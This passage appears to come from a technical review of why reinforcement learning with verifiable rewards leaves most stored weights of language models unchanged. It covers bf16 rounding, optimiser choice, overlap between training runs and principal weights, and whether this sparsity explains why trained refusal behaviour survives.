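Measurements from 2026 include much larger models and report higher sparsity, but most of them compare the model before and after a single training step. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights stayed the same at each step in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that at least 98% stayed the same in four models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Both teams wanted to send less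 data between the machines that train a model and those that sample its answers, so the change per step was the right quantity to measure.

Refusal depends on the total change to the weights, not on the fraction that changes in each step. Hu and colleagues measured a rate of roughly 0.6% per step in their 30-billion-parameter model. If each step changed 0.6% of the weights, chosen at random each time, 45% would have changed at least once after 100 steps and 91% after 400.

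Real runs accumulate changed positions more slowly than this because successive updates often change the same ones. In Hu and colleagues' GRPO run, about three quarters of the positions changed by the tenth update in a typical matrix had already changed in an earlier update. If each update had changed positions at random, only about 6% would have.

There are still few counts of the total change in large models trained by RLVR. One is 86.0% for R1-Zero, though it relies on the fixed tolerance. Zhu and colleagues report another, 91.7% for UloRL-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model.

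### Retraining only the changed weights

The experiment in which Mukherjee and colleagues froze every weight outside the subnetwork has four steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way and save the result.
2. Compare the result with the starting model. Give each weight a mark m of 1 if it changed and 0 if it did not. These marks are the update mask.
3. Go back to the starting model and train it again with the same data, settings and number of steps. Before every update, multiply each weight's gradient by its mark, so that the weights marked 0 cannot move.
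4. Compare the two trained models.

Two experiments compared training only the subnetwork with training all the weights, one using DPO on Tülu 3 and the other using PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two trained models matched to within 0.00001 on 94.0% of the weights with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME, and to within 0.0001 on all of them. With DPO, the model with only the subnetwork trained averaged 41.9 over five tests, compared with 40.3 for the fully trained model. With PRIME, the MATH500 scores were 72.2 and 69.8. The PRIME gain is 12 problems out of 500, so it could be chance.

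The agreement between the weights is less impressive than it looks, because a weight outside the mask matches almost automatically. The first run barely changed it, and the second kept it fixed. If the DPO run left as many weights unchanged as the released Tülu model did, weights outside the mask account for 81.4 of the 94.0 percentage points, and about two thirds of the weights that could really differ matched.

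The perfect match at the wider tolerance may mean even less. The highest learning rate in these runs was 0.0000005, and AdamW typically moves a weight by at most about the learning rate each step. To move by 0.0001, a weight would have to move by that maximum in the same direction for about 200 steps. Many of the weights in the mask may never have moved that far, in which case the starting model would match the trained one nearly as well. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report how many weights in the starting model were within 0.0001 of their trained values.

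The scores do not show that the task needs this particular subnetwork. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, chose which weights to train before training began. For each weight i they estimated the diagonal Fisher information,

F_i = average, over answers y sampled from the model, of ( ∂ log π(y | x) / ∂w_i )²

which is large if a small change to the weight would strongly affect the probabilities of the model's own answers. They then trained only the weights with the highest values. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of the improvement on MATH500 that training all of them gave, and training 5% gave 99%. Random subsets of the same size did substantially worse. Zhang and colleagues note that the useful subset need not be unique. A model may therefore have many small groups of weights through which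 it can learn the same maths, and the update mask records the ones that a particular run happened to use.

Sparse updates also occur outside training with verifiable rewards. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, found them after on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model guides it on every token. Here too, training only the changed weights gave nearly the full performance.

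The retraining test cannot show whether sparse updates protect refusal, even if it is repeated with harmful requests. Its two trained models have almost the same weights, so they should refuse about equally often whether the original run preserved refusal or destroyed it. A useful experiment would have to compare different masks, for example by training two separate groups of weights on the same maths, and check whether refusal survived better with one than with the other.

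### Whether separate runs change the same weights

The explanation's second claim is that RLVR changes roughly the same weights each time. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by training Tülu 3 with DPO twice, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the order of the data. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights.

Scaled to a model with 1,000 weights, each run changed 367. If the second run's changes had fallen at random, they would have included about 135 of the first run's 367 (36.7%). They actually included about 222 (60.5%). This overlap is much larger than chance would predict, but the second run did not change the other 145, about 40% of the weights the first run changed.

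In a harder test, Mukherjee and colleagues compared two runs that started from the same Eurus-2 model but differed in seed, data and algorithm. DPO changed 12.9% of the weights and PRIME changed 23.0%. PRIME changed 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23.0% expected by chance, and DPO changed 33.2% of the weights that PRIME changed, compared with 12.9% expected by chance. The overlap percentages differ only because PRIME changed more weights. In a model with 1,000 weights, DPO would change 129 and PRIME would change 230, with about 76 in common.

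Zhu and colleagues used another measure, the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of weights that both runs changed by the number that at least one of them changed. If two runs change shares p and q of the weights at random, the expected value is

J_chance = pq / (p + q − pq)

Among the five RLVR models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the changed weights in one layer's matrices had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.58, against about 0.43 expected by chance. When two runs change equally many weights, a Jaccard overlap of J means that they share 2J/(1 + J) of their changes, so these figures correspond to about 73% and 60% on Mukherjee and colleagues' scale.

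The next table gives all the comparisons on both scales, with the value expected by chance in brackets. Where two runs changed different numbers of weights, the overlap is the share of the smaller mask that is also in the larger one. The last column rescales the overlap so that 0% is the value expected by chance and 100% means the larger mask contains all of the smaller one.

| Runs compared | Overlap | Jaccard | From chance to maximum |
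|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, different seeds | 60.5% (36.7%) | 0.43 (0.22) | 38% |
| DPO, different data | 67.1% (36.7%) | 0.24 (0.12) | 48% |
| DPO and PRIME, different seeds and data | 59.1% (23.0%) | 0.27 (0.09) | 47% |
| Five RLVR models, one layer | 73% (60%) | 0.58 (0.43) | 33% |

Most of the 73% agreement that Zhu and colleagues report would be expected by chance, because each run changed about 60% of the weights in that layer. They describe the updates as highly consistent across runs, but after allowing for chance, their models agree no more than the two DPO runs did. Two of the five models also come from the same Nvidia project and were trained on the same mixture of data, which may have raised the average.

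Rounding may explain even the agreement above chance. The chance figures assume every weight is equally likely to change, but rounding makes small weights more likely to change visibly than large ones. Two runs would then tend to change the same small weights even if they had nothing else in common. A better baseline would pick random positions with the same mix of weight sizes as the real mask.

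Two runs that change the same weight may change it differently. Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the updates of two RLVR models, which is 1 if the updates point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. The similarity was close to zero in nearly every layer for one pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models and one pair of 7-billion-parameter models. So even if one run's change to a weight does not affect refusal, another run's change to the same weight might.

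For refusal, it also matters how often one run changes a weight that another left unchanged. One of the two DPO runs with different seeds changed about 23% of the weights that the other left unchanged. In the layer that Zhu and colleagues examined, the figure was about 40%. If refusal survives one run, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will survive the next. Sparsity would be a stronger explanation for why refusal survives if RLVR tended to avoid a particular kind of weight and refusal depended on weights of that kind.

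## How rounding and step size leave weights unchanged

A computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits. If training moves a weight by less than the gap to the next number the format can hold, the stored value may not change. Much of the sparsity in RLVR updates comes from this rounding, so it is unclear whether the unchanged weights help protect refusal.

### The gaps between bf16 numbers

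The bf16 format uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its mantissa. The exponent selects a range between two neighbouring powers of two, and the mantissa divides that range into 128 equal steps. For a weight whose size lies between 2^e and 2^(e+1), the gap between neighbouring stored values is therefore

spacing = 2^e / 128 = 2^(e − 7)

A weight near 0.02 lies between 2^−6 (0.015625) and 2^−5 (0.03125), so the spacing between stored values is 2^−13, or about 0.000122. The three closest are 0.019897, 0.020020 and 0.020142. If a weight starts at 0.020020 and training adds 0.00005, the result rounds back to 0.020020. The stored value changes only when the weight has moved by more than half the spacing, about 0.000061.

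The spacing between bf16 values doubles at every power of two, so larger weights have to move further before their stored value changes. The required movement is always between about 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight's size. The 32-bit format fp32 has 23 mantissa bits, and its spacing near 0.02 is 65,536 times smaller than bf16's.

A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can miss changes to weights below about 0.002, because the spacing between bf16 values there is smaller than the tolerance. In *The path not taken*, Zhu and colleagues give the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. The weight moves past more than 130 stored values, but a check using the fixed tolerance would count it as unchanged.

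It is less clear why the fixed tolerance hid changes to about a quarter of the weights in DeepScaleR and DeepCoder. Miahi and Belilovsky found that only about 5% of weights in six models were smaller than 0.001, which suggests that roughly a tenth are smaller than 0.002. DeepScaleR and DeepCoder may have more small weights. Or their developers may have published them in a finer format than bf16. The relative tolerance of 0.1% would then count some changes that bf16 would have rounded away, and the sparsity of these models in bf16 would be higher than Zhu and colleagues report.

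### How far one training step moves a weight

Most developers train with Adam or its variant AdamW. Leaving out a small term that shrinks the weights, the step for each weight is

Δw = − η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant. If the gradient is the same at every step, m equals the gradient and √v equals its size, so the weight moves by η however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero and the weight moves less.

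The step can exceed the learning rate η, but Miahi and Belilovsky prove that it stays below 10η under the default settings and below about 1.4η under the settings used for several well-known models. When they designed an artificial sequence of gradients to produce a large step under the default settings, the step reached only 6.6η.

The next table combines the step size with the bf16 spacing. It assumes that every step is as large as the learning rate and goes in the same direction.

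| Size of weight | Movement needed | Steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 | Steps at 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000004 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.000015 | about 15 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.000061 | about 61 | about 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.000244 | about 244 | about 24 |

Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for their own RLVR runs, and Miahi and Belilovsky used 0.000003 for most of theirs. Half the weights in the models Miahi and Belilovsky measured were larger than about 0.012. They calculate that about 96% of weights are too large for one ordinary step at their learning rate to change the stored value.

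They also found that about 99% of the gradient's entries were non-zero at each step, although about 99% of the stored weights stayed the same. Zero gradients therefore don't explain why the updates are sparse. RLVR computes a change for nearly every weight, but rounding leaves most of the stored values the same.

### Whether small steps add up

What happens to a movement too small for bf16 depends on whether the training program also keeps a finer copy of the weights.

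Without a higher-precision copy of the weights, the program adds each step directly to the bf16 weight and rounds the result. A weight of 0.020020 that receives 1,000 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction rounds back to 0.020020 every time. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) concerns this problem in models that produce a robot's actions from images and text.

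The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in fp32. The program adds each step to the master copy and makes a new bf16 copy from it for the model's calculations. The same weight then moves steadily in the master copy, and after about 61 steps the bf16 copy jumps to 0.020142.

A master copy hardly changes the sparsity of a single step, because few weights cross a rounding boundary in one step. When Miahi and Belilovsky trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with an fp32 master copy, more than 99.4% of its bf16 weights stayed the same at each step. The master copy makes a difference over a whole run, because it preserves small changes that pure bf16 training loses permanently.

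Weight changes in RLVR seem to depend on this accumulation. In pure bf16 training at a learning rate of 0.000001, an ordinary step could change only weights smaller than about 0.0005 in magnitude. If Miahi and Belilovsky's measurements are typical, under 5% of weights are that small. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RLVR at that learning rate and changed about 20% of its weights, so most of those changes must have built up over many steps.

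But if small steps add up, why do so many weights stay the same after hundreds or thousands of them? The answer may be that the steps mostly cancel out. A thousand steps of 0.000001 in one direction move a weight by 0.001, which is enough to change any weight smaller than 0.5, and so nearly every weight in the model. If the direction is random at each step, the typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps:

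0.000001 · √1000 ≈ 0.00003

A movement of that size can change only weights smaller than about 0.016, so it would leave a large share of the model unchanged.

Steps seem to cancel more in reinforcement learning than in SFT. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between each new gradient and the running average of earlier ones was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. If these values are typical, successive steps move the weights in nearly the same direction in SFT but have almost no direction in common in reinforcement learning. That could make updates dense in SFT and sparse in reinforcement learning, even at the same learning rate.

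The SFT value is surprisingly high, though, because each step normally uses different examples. A similarity near zero also doesn't rule out a weak but steady drift, which could change many weights over a long run. Such a drift would fit the lower sparsity of the models that Nvidia trained for more than 3,000 steps.

### Testing the role of rounding

If rounding causes the sparsity, training in a finer format should remove it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found sparse updates when they trained in bf16. When they repeated the training in fp32, the models performed identically and the updates showed no sparsity. They do not give the percentages or scores behind this comparison.

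Hu and colleagues give more detailed evidence by comparing bf16 and fp32 weights within the same run. In a 30-billion-parameter model, each update changed less than 1% of the bf16 weights but more than 99.4% of the fp32 master weights. They found this in all five reinforcement learning settings they tried. Sparsity was weak in fp32, strong in fp16 (a 16-bit format with a longer mantissa than bf16), stronger in bf16 and strongest in an 8-bit format. The training was identical for each format, so only the rounding can explain these differences.

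Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of rounding by raising the learning rate, so that more updates would be large enough to change weights stored in bf16. They report that the sparsity largely disappeared, but not which learning rates they used or how many weights changed. The test is also weaker than changing the number format, because larger steps affect what the model learns as well as how many updates survive rounding.

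Miahi and Belilovsky also varied the learning rate, from 0.0000005 to 0.000005, and found that higher rates made updates slightly less sparse. Even at the highest rate, over 97% of weights were identical between copies of the model 32 steps apart. This is consistent with the results of Zhu and colleagues, who measured sparsity over a longer period and may have used higher rates.

People usually run these models in bf16, and in that format the unchanged weights are exactly equal to the old ones, so the sparsity is not only a measurement error. RLVR can change few of the stored weights in the model people use, even when it has changed nearly every weight in the master copy.

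The fp32 result is still a serious problem for the sparse-update explanation of why refusal survives. If a model trained in fp32 changes nearly every weight and refuses just as reliably, then leaving weights exactly unchanged cannot be protecting refusal. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusal, so we do not know whether "identical performance" would extend to it.

Someone could test whether sparsity explains why refusal survives by saving one trained model's fp32 weights, rounding a second copy to bf16, and giving both copies the same harmful requests. The fp32 copy would have a dense update and the bf16 copy a sparse one. Rounding moves each weight by at most 0.4%, so the two would probably refuse about equally often. If they did, refusal might still survive because RLVR makes small changes, but then the size of the changes would matter, and we would learn little from counting the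 weights that changed.

### How the optimiser changes the count

Plain SGD does not divide by √v, so its step is simply

Δw = − η · g

where g is the current gradient. Under Adam, a weight with consistently tiny gradients still moves by about the learning rate. Under SGD it moves by a tiny amount, which is much more likely to disappear in rounding.

To see which part of AdamW makes its updates denser, Mukherjee and colleagues removed its two main parts separately. One is the division by √v, which adapts the step size to each weight. The other is momentum, the averaging of recent gradients. The results for Qwen3-8B, trained on maths with GRPO, were:

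| Optimiser | Adapts step size | Momentum | Weights unchanged | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | yes | yes | 91.30% | 69.5 |
| RMSProp | yes | no | 86.47% | 71.1 |
| SGD with momentum | no | yes | 99.99% | 67.3 |
| SGD | no | no | 99.99% | 70.0 |

AdamW and RMSProp, which adapt the step size, changed around a tenth of the weights, while the two optimisers without adaptive step sizes changed about one in ten thousand. Momentum made comparatively little difference. The models performed about equally well, and some of the gaps between them are probably noise. For example, RMSProp's lead comes from a single 30-problem competition test, on which it scored 83.3% and AdamW scored 63.3%.

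SGD also worked in other settings. On Qwen3-1.7B it averaged 56.8 on the maths tests, compared with 58.2 for AdamW, and did better than AdamW on code. In a 500-step run on tasks that became harder as the model improved, SGD averaged 56.5 and AdamW 57.1. SGD left 99.84% of the weights unchanged in that run, and AdamW left 86.69% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues state in their abstract that SGD updates fewer than 0.02% of the weights. That holds for the 8-billion-parameter model in the table, but in the GRPO runs on the smaller model SGD updated between 0.06% and 0.16%.

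These counts use the fixed tolerance of 0.00001, so they may miss changes to small weights. SGD needed a much larger learning rate than AdamW, so learning rates are comparable only between runs with the same kind of optimiser.

The experiment also suggests that small gradients alone don't explain why RLVR updates are sparse. Small gradients give small steps under SGD, but the usual RLVR run uses AdamW. Making every gradient a hundred times smaller would hardly change AdamW's steps, because m and √v would shrink together. The sparsity must therefore come mainly from the low learning rate and from steps that cancel out.

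Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that RLVR can do without adaptive steps because its gradients are of similar size across the model, so there is less need to adjust the step for each weight. In one model, they found that the standard deviation of √v, which tracks the size of each weight's recent gradients, was about 22 times larger across the weights in SFT than in RLVR.

### Different learning rates in RLVR and SFT

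Developers usually run SFT at a higher learning rate than RLVR, often around 0.00001 instead of 0.000001. At the higher rate, a weight of 0.02 needs about 6 steps in one direction before its stored value changes, compared with about 61 at the lower rate. So SFT would tend to change more stored weights than RLVR even if both methods pushed the same weights equally consistently.

Step size confounds the comparisons between released models. Zhu and colleagues' table, for instance, lists each model's training method and data but not its learning rate. Even for the two closely matched UniReason models, the table does not show how much of the difference in sparsity comes from the method and how much from the step size.

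DPO trains on existing answers, as SFT does, yet its updates to the Tülu 3 models were sparse, which also suggests that the learning rate matters. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of at most 0.0000005 in their own DPO runs for their 2025 paper. At that rate, a weight of 0.02 must move in the same direction for more than 120 steps before its rounded value changes.

A fair comparison would train the same starting model with both methods, using the same optimiser, learning rate, number of updates and number format. The learning rate would probably need to be low, because Miahi and Belilovsky warn that higher rates make reinforcement learning unstable.

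The learning rate could also create a misleading correlation between sparse updates and the survival of refusal. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate in SFT, the model lost less of its performance on other tasks. A lower rate should also leave more stored weights unchanged. Models with sparser updates would then tend to keep more of their old behaviour because both results follow from smaller steps, even if leaving weights unchanged did not itself preserve refusal.

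### Whether weight size explains the overlap between runs

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone can't explain the sparsity, because verl, a widely used program for reinforcement learning on language models, keeps the optimiser's running averages and sums of gradients in fp32. They conclude that RLVR must also consistently tend to make its visible changes in particular parts of the model.

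The running averages would not be enough, because small movements also have to accumulate in the weights. But Mukherjee and colleagues, who also used verl, list an fp32 master copy among what AdamW training keeps in memory. So Zhu and colleagues are right that rounding alone does not decide which weights stay the same over a whole run. That also depends on how far each weight has moved in total.

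Even if every weight moved by a similar random amount, separate RLVR runs would overlap in which weights they visibly change, because each would tend to change the small ones. The overlap therefore does not by itself show that RLVR prefers particular parts of the model. Zhu and colleagues found that visible changes are more common among small weights than chance would predict, and they attribute this to rounding, but their baseline for the overlap between runs does not account for weight size.

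*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also does not correct for weight size. It compares which weights RLVR changed in models trained on different subjects. On average about 30% of the weights changed, so the baseline is a pair of random masks that each cover 30% of the positions. The real masks overlapped more than the random ones, even under different thresholds for counting a change. But varying the threshold does not remove the effect of weight size, since small weights would cross most such thresholds more easily.

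A simple model shows how much overlap size alone could produce. Suppose that:

- the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero;
- each run moves every weight by a normally distributed random amount, unrelated to the weight's size or to the other run;
- a weight visibly changes if it moves by more than a fixed fraction of its size.

In this model, if each run changes half the weights, the second run changes two thirds of those that the first run changed, more than the half we might expect. A weight changes in both runs only if its size, multiplied by the fixed fraction, is smaller than both movements. When each run changes half the weights, this product and the two movements have the same distribution, so the product is the smallest of the three a third of the time. A third of all weights therefore change in both runs, which is two thirds of the half that changed in the first.

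The same calculation can use the shares of weights that changed in real runs:

| Runs compared | Expected if positions are random | Expected from size alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with two seeds, share of one run's changes repeated in the other | 36.7% | 63% | 60.5% |
| Five RLVR models, Jaccard overlap in one layer | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

So weight size alone could explain all of the extra overlap between the two DPO runs and most of the extra overlap between the RLVR models. This explanation would also fit Wu and colleagues' finding that two RLVR models' updates point in almost unrelated directions, because it assumes that the runs share only the sizes of the starting weights.

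The model is crude, since real weights are not exactly normally distributed and some probably move further than others for reasons unrelated to rounding. The DPO count also used the fixed tolerance, which hides some changes to the smallest weights. The close match could therefore be partly luck. Still, it shows that overlap above the random baseline is not good evidence that RLVR is more likely to change certain weights for any reason besides their size.

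No one appears to have published a comparison with a baseline matched for weight size, though it would need no new training. For each matrix, a researcher could group weights of similar starting size, shuffle the changed positions within each group, and measure how much the shuffled masks from different runs overlap. If the real masks overlapped no more than the shuffled ones, there would be no evidence that the runs share more than a tendency to change small weights. In that case, refusal could depend on consistently unchanged weights only if it depended mainly on large ones.

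## Which weights reinforcement learning tends to avoid

In *The path not taken*, Zhu and colleagues argue that RLVR avoids changing the parts of a model that most influence its output, and that rounding only makes this easier to see. If they are right, the sparse-update explanation holds in a stronger form. Old behaviour would survive because the changes fall where they do little harm, and the number of changed weights would matter little.

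### The three parts of the account

Zhu and colleagues call their account the Three-Gate Theory. It makes three claims:

1. Each RLVR step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly.
2. The structure of the pretrained weights steers that small step away from the most influential directions.
3. Rounding to bf16 hides the smallest movements, so the update looks sparse.

The first claim depends on RLVR training the model on its own answers. A step moves the model towards a reweighted version of itself, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to

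π(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / β )

where R is the reward and a smaller β gives the reward more influence. Zhu and colleagues prove that a small enough step changes the model by a KL divergence no larger, roughly, than the divergence between this target and the old model. SFT has no such limit, because its written answers can be very unlike the model's own.

Some algorithms have no KL penalty, including DAPO, the GRPO variant that Zhu and colleagues used for most of their runs. For these, the proof assumes that clipping keeps every probability ratio within its limits. In practice, clipping only removes the incentive to move a ratio further past those limits, so a step can still overshoot them.

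The next part of the argument turns a small change in output into a small change in the weights. For a short step d, which lists the change to every weight,

D_KL ≈ ½ · dᵀ F d

The matrix F extends the Fisher information from single weights to movement in any direction. Zhu and colleagues call the output's sensitivity to such movement curvature. Suppose the divergence is at most K, and the curvature is at least μ in every direction the step uses. Then ½ · μ · ‖d‖² cannot exceed K, and so

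‖d‖ ≤ √(2K / μ)

where ‖d‖ is the length of the step, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A short step can turn a matrix's leading directions only so far. These are the directions with the largest singular values. If θ is the largest angle by which the top k directions turn, and K and μ now refer to one matrix W, then

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σ_k − σ_{k+1}) ≤ √(2K / μ) / (σ_k − σ_{k+1})

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the update, and σ_k is the k-th singular value of the original matrix. If ‖ΔW‖ is 0.05, σ_8 is 10 and σ_9 is 8, the top eight directions can turn by at most 1.4 degrees. If σ_9 is 9.9 instead, they can turn by up to 30 degrees.

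### What the bounds leave open

The weight bound becomes very loose where curvature is near zero. With K = 0.0001, the maximum step length is 0.14 at a curvature of 0.01 and 14 at a curvature of 0.000001.

Real models even have directions with zero curvature. In each attention layer, which moves information between tokens, a value matrix produces numbers that an output matrix multiplies. We can rotate those numbers by changing the value matrix and undo the rotation by changing the output matrix. This changes many weights a great deal but leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Zhu and colleagues exclude such directions by assuming a minimum curvature μ. They do not measure μ, because calculating curvature for long answers would take too much compute.

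Both bounds also cover only a single step, and steps can add up. If curvature stays constant, divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so a thousand steps with a divergence of 0.000001 each could produce a total of about 1 if they all went in the same direction, or about 0.001 if their directions were unrelated. Steps in RLVR seem to cancel more than steps in SFT. But when Zhu and colleagues trained a model with DAPO and no KL penalty, its divergence from the starting model rose steadily.

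*PRISM* (2026) tracked the weights over 960 steps of reinforcement learning. Most of the movement came in the first 200 to 400 steps, then levelled off. The set of changed weights grew as training went on.

A more basic problem is that a limit on the length of a step does not determine its direction. The divergence limit allows longer movements where curvature is low, but the gradient decides where the step actually goes, and the gradient is small in those directions. GRPO scales its scores so that their average square is about 1. It follows that, at the start of an update, the reward's gradient g along any direction v of length 1 satisfies

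|g · v| ≤ √(vᵀ F v)

The reward therefore produces almost no gradient where curvature is near zero. Plain SGD would move the model mainly in directions of high curvature, although AdamW weakens this tendency by evening out the step sizes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a model learned well through the weights with the highest Fisher information, which also counts against the second claim.

### Leading directions after RLVR and after SFT

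The second claim therefore needs evidence from real updates. Zhu and colleagues compared the singular values and leading directions of weight matrices before and after training. One comparison used Qwen3-8B-Base, which another team had trained with SFT and then RLVR. Another used the two UniReason models, both trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with SFT and the other with RLVR.

In both cases, the leading directions turned much less under RLVR than under SFT, and the singular values stayed nearly the same. The 14-billion-parameter comparison is fairer because both methods started from the same model. But a smaller update turns the leading directions less regardless of which directions it favors, so a comparison has to control for the size of the update to show that RLVR avoids the leading ones.

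Yu and colleagues provide the numbers for a rough correction. They measured spectral drift, the total change in a matrix's singular values relative to their original size. Their models have 1.5 billion parameters. In the SFT runs, the teacher was a model trained by RLVR (DeepScaleR or JustRL).

| Training | Size of update, relative to the weights | Spectral drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR, DeepScaleR | 0.073% | 0.0020% |
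| SFT, DeepScaleR as teacher | 0.828% | 0.0178% |
| RLVR, JustRL | 0.497% | 0.2043% |
| SFT, JustRL as teacher | 0.719% | 0.0142% |

In the first pair, the SFT update was about 11 times larger than the RLVR update but caused only about 9 times as much drift in the singular values, so the RLVR update caused slightly more drift for its size. JustRL is a clearer exception, since its update was smaller than that of the matching SFT run but caused 14 times as much drift. This adjustment for size is approximate, because the sizes cover the whole model and the drift figures are medians over its matrices. Even so, RLVR seems to preserve singular values mainly when its updates are small.

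In *GCPO*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the GRPO update at single training steps involved a matrix's top eight input or output directions. On average, 93.8% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries) lay outside those directions in Qwen3-8B and 97.7% in GLM4-9B. They consider this consistent with earlier findings that RLVR avoids the leading directions, though the overlap was still greater than chance would produce.

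But eight directions are very few among thousands. Yang and colleagues give the overlap expected from an update with a random direction:

chance overlap = 1 − (rows − 8) · (columns − 8) / (rows · columns)

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a common size in models like these, chance overlap is 0.4%. With only 1,024 rows, it is 1.0%. The 6.2% overlap in Qwen3-8B is several times larger, so those updates were biased towards the leading directions. The 2.3% in GLM4-9B is harder to interpret because chance overlap is higher in narrow matrices. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for GRPO, ten times the rate in Zhu and colleagues' runs, and a lower rate might reduce this bias.

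### Principal weights

Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. Since they could not measure curvature directly, they used principal weights, which Liu and colleagues had introduced in 2025 for SFT on reasoning. To find them, one keeps only a matrix's leading directions and selects the positions with the largest entries in the resulting approximation. These are not always the largest weights. Take the matrix

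```
2   2   0
2   2   0
0   0   3
```

The matrix has singular values 4, 3 and 0. Its best rank-1 approximation keeps the four 2s and replaces the 3 with zero, so the 2s are the principal weights even though the 3 is larger.

Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR's visible changes fell on principal weights less often than they would by chance. When they excluded principal weights that were also small, the overlap dropped further. They conclude that RLVR avoids principal weights while SFT targets them.

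Rounding alone could produce the same pattern. Principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides more of the changes to large weights. Removing the small principal weights leaves a group whose weights are larger on average, so the group's overlap with the visible changes should fall.

Yu and colleagues measured the overlap in several models, defining principal weights as the top 10% of positions. The last column of the table gives a prediction from weight size alone, based on the simple model of rounding described earlier, in which every weight moves by a random amount unrelated to its size.

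| Training | Weights visibly changed | Changes that fell on principal weights | Predicted from size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, Qwen2.5-VL | 12.0% | 4.70% | 4.9% |
| RLVR, DeepScaleR | 22.1% | 5.31% | 5.2% |
| RLVR, JustRL | 65.3% | 8.35% | 7.7% |
| SFT, JustRL as teacher | 71.0% | 8.49% | 8.1% |
| SFT, DeepScaleR as teacher | 73.4% | 8.76% | 8.3% |

The overlap with principal weights would be 10% by chance. The overlap for SFT was slightly lower, so SFT did not target principal weights in these models. JustRL changed about as many weights as the SFT runs and had almost the same overlap. The overlap seems to depend on how many weights visibly changed, not on whether the method was RLVR or SFT.

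The prediction needs one further assumption, about how much of the matrix its leading directions account for. In a large square matrix of random numbers, the top tenth of the singular values accounts for 31% of the sum of squared weights. If a share p of the weights visibly changes, the entries of the low-rank approximation at the changed positions then have a variance of

1 − 0.31 · sin(πp) / (πp)

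relative to all its entries. The predicted overlap is the probability that a normally distributed number with this variance falls beyond the cutoff for the top 10%.

The close match is probably partly luck. Leading directions usually account for more of a trained matrix than of a random one, and accounting for this would lower the predictions. The observed overlaps would then be higher than size alone predicts, whereas they should be lower if RLVR avoided principal weights. The model also predicts that 39% of DeepScaleR's changes fall in the smallest 10% of weights, but the observed share is 29.7%. The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 may have hidden some changes to these small weights.

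Zhu and colleagues found the same signs of avoidance in models trained with DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model. Neither method samples answers during training, so the pattern does not require training on the model's own answers. It may simply accompany small updates.

### Training only some of the weights

If RLVR avoids principal weights because they are unsuitable for it, training only those weights should work badly. Zhu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by choosing the trainable weights before training and freezing the rest. The scores are averages over four maths tests:

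| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 58.6% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or non-principal | 74.0% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74.0% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score, but it was only about 1.5 points below the score from training the other half. Training the principal weights for 500 steps gave the same score as training the non-principal weights for 320, so the principal weights may just take longer to train. Rounding would slow their training, because large weights need more steps to change in bf16. Zhu and colleagues did not train a random half of the weights, so we cannot tell whether the principal half is unusually poor.

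They also compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the matrix's leading directions. PiSSA gave no clear benefit in RLVR and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. This fits their account, but PiSSA starts with larger numbers in its low-rank matrices, so the same learning rate probably changes the model more.

Yang and colleagues ran a stronger test. They took one GRPO update to Qwen3-8B and enlarged or reduced the part that overlapped with the leading directions, while keeping the update's overall size fixed. Accuracy on a tool-use test fell as this part grew and rose when they removed it. A matching change in random directions did much less damage. Movement in the leading directions therefore seems especially harmful, even if RLVR does not reliably avoid it.

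Their method, GCPO, learns a low-rank update that cannot affect the top eight directions. They trained models on maths and then tested them on tool use and code. GLM4-9B lost 15.0 points on tool use after ordinary GRPO but gained 0.9 after GCPO. It gained 0.7 after GRPO with ordinary LoRA, which lacks this restriction, so the restriction itself added very little protection. Much of the damage under ordinary GRPO may come from the learning rate, which is normal for LoRA but high for training all the weights.

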